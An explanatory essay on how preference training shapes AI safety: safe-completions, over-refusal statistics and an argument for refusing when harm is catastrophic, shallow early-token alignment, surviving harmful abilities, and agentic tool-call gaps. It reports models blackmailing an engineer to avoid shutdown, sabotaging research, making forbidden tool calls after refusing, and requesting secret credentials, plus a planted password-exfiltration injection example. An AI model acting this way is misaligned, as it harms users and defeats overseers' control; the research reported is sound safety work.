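OpenAI went further in August 2025 and stopped treating refusal as the goal of safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the problem with two prompts about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both asked for the same electrical details, but one was worded like an engineering exercise and the other sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to decide from the request whether to refuse, answered the first in full and gave the second a one-line refusal.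 Since the details were the same, o3 had either given out dangerous information or refused a harmless request.

Safe-completion training judges what the reply contains. It starts by training the model on examples of three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general information and leaves out the operational detail
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if the model can't safely help even in part

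Reinforcement learning then scores each final reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A serious violation of the policy gets a safety score of 0 and a borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, which means doing what the user asked, or indirect, which means serving the user's wider interests with a clear explanation or a safer alternative. The table applies the formula to two requests:

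| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners: warning (A) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Cleaners: refusal (B) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Cleaners: scolding refusal (C) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Burglary: detailed plan | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Burglary: refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Burglary: refusal with alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The bare refusal's score has fallen from nearly the maximum to 0.10, and on both prompts the policy can score much higher by writing a better response. In the burglary case, the better response is the hostage negotiator's reply. Helpfulness cannot make up for the harm in the detailed plan, though it could in a weighted sum with a low weight on safety.

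The product still depends on an accurate safety score. If the safety model misclassifies the warning about cleaners as a recipe and scores it 0.1, the warning's reward falls to 0.09 and the refusal again has the higher reward.

OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on illicit behaviour. The old version required the model to refuse any prompt that sought instructions for wrongdoing or closely resembled such a request. The test is now whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A user can now ask how car thieves operate and get an overview of well-known methods. If the user states a clear intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

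Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but differed in many other ways. People then judged pairs of replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
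|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Replies judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched models | Judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Replies judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Judged the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The mistakes also became less serious. In the matched comparison, replies that people rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, safety fell slightly in the matched comparison on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor.

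These results are better evidence that refusals improved than that unnecessary refusals became rarer. Graders scored helpfulness from 1 to 4 on about 9,000 prompts, and the matched model gained more than a point on malicious requests but only a little on benign ones. A bare refusal scores 1 on this scale and safety advice scores 2, so a model could gain a point on malicious requests while still declining all of them. GPT-5's reply to the engineering version of the pyrotechnics prompt also withheld the figures that o3 had given, suggested certified equipment and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. That reply is safer, but a licensed fireworks technician would have found o3's more useful.

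Jordan's figures suggest that the problem persists, since GPT-5 mini still refused 26% of OR-Bench-Hard, but the judges counted an offer to do a different task as a refusal, so that figure may include constructive redirections that OpenAI wants. Refusal rates on harmful prompts are ambiguous too. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote refusals to only 71% of HarmBench requests, against 98% for Haiku 4.5, but some of its other replies may have been safe partial answers.

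Other developers have taken a similar approach. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, to prefer replies that both followed its policy and were more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on explanations and safer alternatives. Its method is more conservative than OpenAI's because it preserves the model's decision to refuse and changes only the content of the refusal.

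### When refusing too much may be worth it

Some developers accept over-refusal in order to prevent rare disasters. Suppose that refusing an innocent request does 1 unit of harm and helping a malicious user does H units. Refusing then does less expected harm whenever the chance that the user is malicious exceeds 1 / (H + 1). If H is 10, the threshold is about 9%. If H is 100,000, as it might be for help with a biological weapon, the developer should refuse everyone who asks, even if only one user in 50,000 is malicious.

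Anthropic made this kind of choice when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It said that the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could substantially help attackers, and that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner. The safeguards covered most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both justified blocks and false alarms.

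These safeguards are separate classifiers, not refusals that the model learned from preference pairs. This strengthens Anthropic's case, because when a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, so a false alarm often meant a somewhat worse answer rather than none. A developer can also adjust a classifier without retraining the chatbot. By September, Anthropic had reduced the false alarms for Fable 5.1, although it kept a wide margin because the new model was better at hacking. Caution that comes from a reward model is harder to confine to one subject, as Llama 2-Chat's reply about the dessert shows.

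The argument for caution also assumes that a refusal prevents much more harm than it causes, which is probably false for the cleaners question. Reply A gives a malicious user little that isn't on a bleach label, while replies B and C could leave someone else to mix the two cleaners without knowing the danger.

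## Where the learned safety does not reach

Safety training that makes a model over-refuse can still be too limited in other ways. It may change only the first few words of a reply, leave the model able to produce harmful text, or have little effect on tasks that annotators never compared. A developer can fix one of these problems without fixing the others.

### Safety in the opening words

Safety training can make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin. Models learn in pretraining that text which starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and chatbots tend to start their refusals in the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has no safety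 training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Qi and colleagues compared a chat model's predictions with its base model's at each token of a harmful answer. The two differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as a model with no safety training would.

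Nothing in the usual training objectives prevents safety training from changing little beyond a reply's first token. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a very improbable first token makes the whole reply improbable, even if the rest would follow with near certainty. Suppose training has to lower the log-probability of a 200-token harmful reply by 20 (an invented figure). It can lower the first token's log-probability by 20 or every token's by 0.1, and the DPO loss is the same either way because it uses only the totals for whole replies.

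Reinforcement learning has the same gap for a different reason. A policy that always opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises the harmful text that would follow one. Example answers written by people don't help either, because people don't naturally start giving harmful instructions and then refuse partway through.

Qi and colleagues argue that this shallowness helps explain several known ways of defeating a model's safeguards. It can also matter when nobody is attacking the model. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on a harmless dataset of conversation summaries raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training but kept the first five tokens of each reply close to the original model's predictions, the rate was only 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. The same dataset barely affected the safety of a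 Gemma model.

To fix this, they trained the model on 256 examples of a kind that annotators would be unlikely to write. Half the time, a refusal directly followed a harmful request. Otherwise, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came between the two. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its other behaviour. The trained model differed from the base model much further into harmful answers and resisted attacks better. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, though that test wouldn't show whether it had started refusing borderline prompts. DOOR, the method that trains refusal and unlearning separately, later used the same kind of example.

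More recent work has extended the effect further into the reply using DPO itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly as standard DPO across three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training. Standard DPO did have some effect there, so shallowness is a matter of degree. The researchers measured this on unsafe replies similar to the training data, and the effect may be weaker on unfamiliar ones.

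When a model continues a harmful answer, its activations may still contain signs that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes taking the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserting it into a half-written reply. A simple classifier could tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the model's activations at that marker, and this became easier as the reply got longer. The activations at the reply's own words gave a much weaker signal. So the model has information that could be used to stop the reply, but its training hasn't reliably connected that information to what it writes next.

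### Abilities that training leaves in place

A model that refuses throughout a reply may still be able to write the harmful version. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for that ability inside GPT-2 medium, a small, old language model, before and after DPO.

The researchers first trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's activations, then searched the weights for vectors that resembled what the classifier had learned. Several of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely when active. Subtracting one toxic direction from the activations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to between 0.245 and 0.305, which is good evidence that these vectors help produce toxic text.

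The researchers then ran DPO on pairs in which the chosen continuation was ordinary and the rejected one deliberately toxic. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208. But the toxic vectors, like the rest of the model's weights, had barely changed, with a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction.

DPO had made the toxic vectors switch on less strongly. Each one contributes to the output only when the model's internal state matches a particular pattern, and DPO's many tiny changes to earlier layers together shifted the internal state away from those patterns. Training had bypassed the toxic features without removing them, and Lee and colleagues could bring the toxicity back with a small change to the weights. They suspect that the KL penalty encourages the small, scattered changes that DPO made.

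GPT-2 medium isn't a chatbot, and toxicity here mostly means offensive wording, so dangerous knowledge may be stored differently. But preference training probably doesn't erase such knowledge either, and developers often wouldn't want it to. Reply A, the warning about household cleaners, and reply D, which helps the user make the gas, both require knowledge of which products react, so erasing that knowledge would prevent the warning too.

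If the ability stays, safety depends largely on how robust the refusal is. In current open models, refusal can depend on a small share of the neurons, which is a particular problem when anyone can download and alter the weights. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) try to spread refusal across more of the network. They identify the neurons that matter most for refusing, then switch them off a few at a time, most important first, while training the model with DPO on 1,000 safety pairs and 1,000 harmless examples. The rest of the network has to learn to refuse without those neurons, which are switched back on at the end.

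The table compares each model before and after this training. The harm score runs from 0 (refusals or useless answers) to 1. The researchers measured it after tampering with the model's safety neurons, and counted the worst of five attempts at each prompt.

| Model | Harm score after tampering | Success rate of ten prompt-based attacks | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 42% → 13% | 2% → 4% |
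| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48% → 18% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53% → 33% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 69% → 27% | 3% → 1% |

More safety data can't explain most of this improvement, because running ordinary DPO on Gemma without switching off any neurons lowered the harm score only to 0.52. The improvement also extended to prompt-based attacks, even though the training data contained no examples of them.

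The over-refusal figures are less reliable because they come from 100 XSTest prompts, the researchers had trained on the other 150, and refusals were detected by matching phrases. On the same test, a rival method, Deep Refusal, made Llama-3-8B refuse 48% of safe prompts, so making a model more robust can easily make it less useful. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that methods for finding safety neurons miss some and wrongly include others. Their training also strengthens refusal without removing the model's harmful ability.

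### From refusing in chat to acting safely

Many language models now work as agents that call tools, for example to open a patient's record or transfer money. Annotators, however, have mostly compared text. Training a model on their preference for "I can't help with that" over a harmful answer does not directly teach it which records it should open.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when they have tools. They wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it asked for protected data or lacked a required approval. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests in chat, and how often it made an unsafe tool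 call on a request it had refused in chat. The last column covers only tests whose system prompt contained explicit safety instructions.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Same, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

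Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to act. Command R looks safest in the third column mainly because it called tools on only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe.

The requests in the versions with tools also named the tools, so either the wording or the setting could have weakened the refusal. Gupta and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that separated harmful requests from harmless ones in chat, and this signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models', mostly by stopping the model from making any call. At least 80% of the remaining calls were still unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call much more than whether that call is safe.

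A model can also refuse a request in writing and still make the forbidden tool call in the same conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found this in all six of the leading models it tested in February. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, it happened in 219 conversations, about one in twenty. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

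They judged the text of the final message, after the tool calls had finished. Some of these models may therefore have read the records before declining to share them. That is better than sharing them, but an annotator who saw only the final message would mark it as a good refusal without knowing that the model had read the records.

### Why Claude's chat training left a gap

In those studies the harmful idea came from the user. Anthropic also tests whether an agent will choose to do harm on its own, using fictional scenarios such as one where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes chose to do harm. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat. They believe that in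 unfamiliar agent tasks, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In one scenario, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

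| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaved well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that also gave ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first attempt is the closest to ordinary safety training, because it shows the model the right behaviour in situations much like the test, but it achieved little. The chats in the last row include no tools and don't tempt the AI to misbehave, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about near copies of the test. So chat data can influence agent behaviour if it teaches reasons the model can apply elsewhere. Training on near copies may also hide misbehaviour that remains in other situations.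 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the training transcripts using scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even less well than the first attempt in the table, and they think the preference model hadn't learned what good behaviour looks like in such scenarios any better than Claude had. A developer who used that model to reward agents would be training them on a score that was unreliable for this kind of decision.

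Other remedies changed the setting or the model's background knowledge. Adding tool definitions to the existing chat tasks substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were no use for the requests. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

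Safety that carries over widely isn't always an improvement. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3 to agree or disagree with 66 statements about personality, none of which mentioned harms. The model's error rate on harmful prompts fell from 6.9% to 2.6%, but it also refused 97.3% of the harmless prompts in a hard set from OR-Bench. Much of what carried over may therefore have been a readiness to refuse.

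### Comparing whole agent runs

The direct way to fill the gap is to collect preferences over what agents do. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, use a grader model to compare complete runs, meaning all of the agent's plans, its tool calls and the results it received. The agent attempts each task four times, and the grader compares all six pairs of attempts. An attempt earns 1 for each win and 0.5 for each tie, and its total is the main part of the reward used in reinforcement learning.

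Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and the web page with the invoice contains a planted instruction to send the company's password to a stranger. The runs and rewards here are invented:

| What the agent did | Wins |
|---|---|
| Ignored the instruction and paid the invoice | 3 |
| Noticed the instruction, stopped and told the user | 2 |
| Opened the password file, then stopped and told the user | 1 |
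| Sent the password | 0 |

The middle two runs both end with an unpaid invoice and a warning to the user. A label based on the final message would be the same for both, although only one agent exposed the password.

An annotator would have to read the whole log and work out when the agent first had reason for suspicion, which steps it could undo and what the user had authorised. Even the top of the ranking is debatable, because if someone has tampered with the page, the invoice may be fake too, in which case stopping was the better choice. Christiano and colleagues' annotators needed a few seconds to compare two video clips, but comparing two long agent runs could take many minutes and require some knowledge of the software. The resulting preference still wouldn't record which step decided it.

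Training on these comparisons halved the harm score of Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.18 to 0.09. The model's refusals of harmful tasks rose from 74% to 87%, while its refusals of harmless tasks rose only from 13% to 15%. When the grader instead scored each run separately, the harm score was 0.14 and the refusal rate for harmful tasks was 79%, which supports using comparisons. Phi-4, a more cautious model, refused fewer harmless tasks after training (19%, down from 43%) but became easier to mislead with planted instructions.

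Agarwal and colleagues report that the grader's rankings became more consistent as training went on. As with graders of single replies, consistent rankings can still be wrong, and an error about when an agent should stop would affect every task.

### One layer among several

Developers can reply that they don't expect preference training to do all of this. Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside its most capable models, and a company that deploys an agent can restrict what its tools will do. On this view, preference training should make harmful attempts rare in normal use and help the model write good replies such as reply A, which a filter can't write. Other safeguards should catch particular dangerous actions and outputs, such as reply D, which a filter can block.

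Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that blocked models' forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. Under a neutral system prompt, the software reduced the share of conversations in which a model revealed private data by 6 to 31 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, although the study could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. Blocking limits the damage from these calls, but how often models attempt them still depends on their training and instructions.

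Layers help most when they fail on different requests. To use invented figures again, if training leaves a model attempting harm on 5% of malicious requests and a filter stops 90% of attempts, 0.5% of malicious requests succeed. That figure holds only if the filter works as well on those 5% as on any others. A request disguised well enough to get past the model's training may also get past the filter.

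One layer can also weaken another. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified an attempt to manipulate it and wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't help bypass security. It then proposed to go ahead and "let the access controls handle" the question of permission, and requested four secret credentials. The access controls blocked the requests, but the same calls would have gone through in the version of the test without them.
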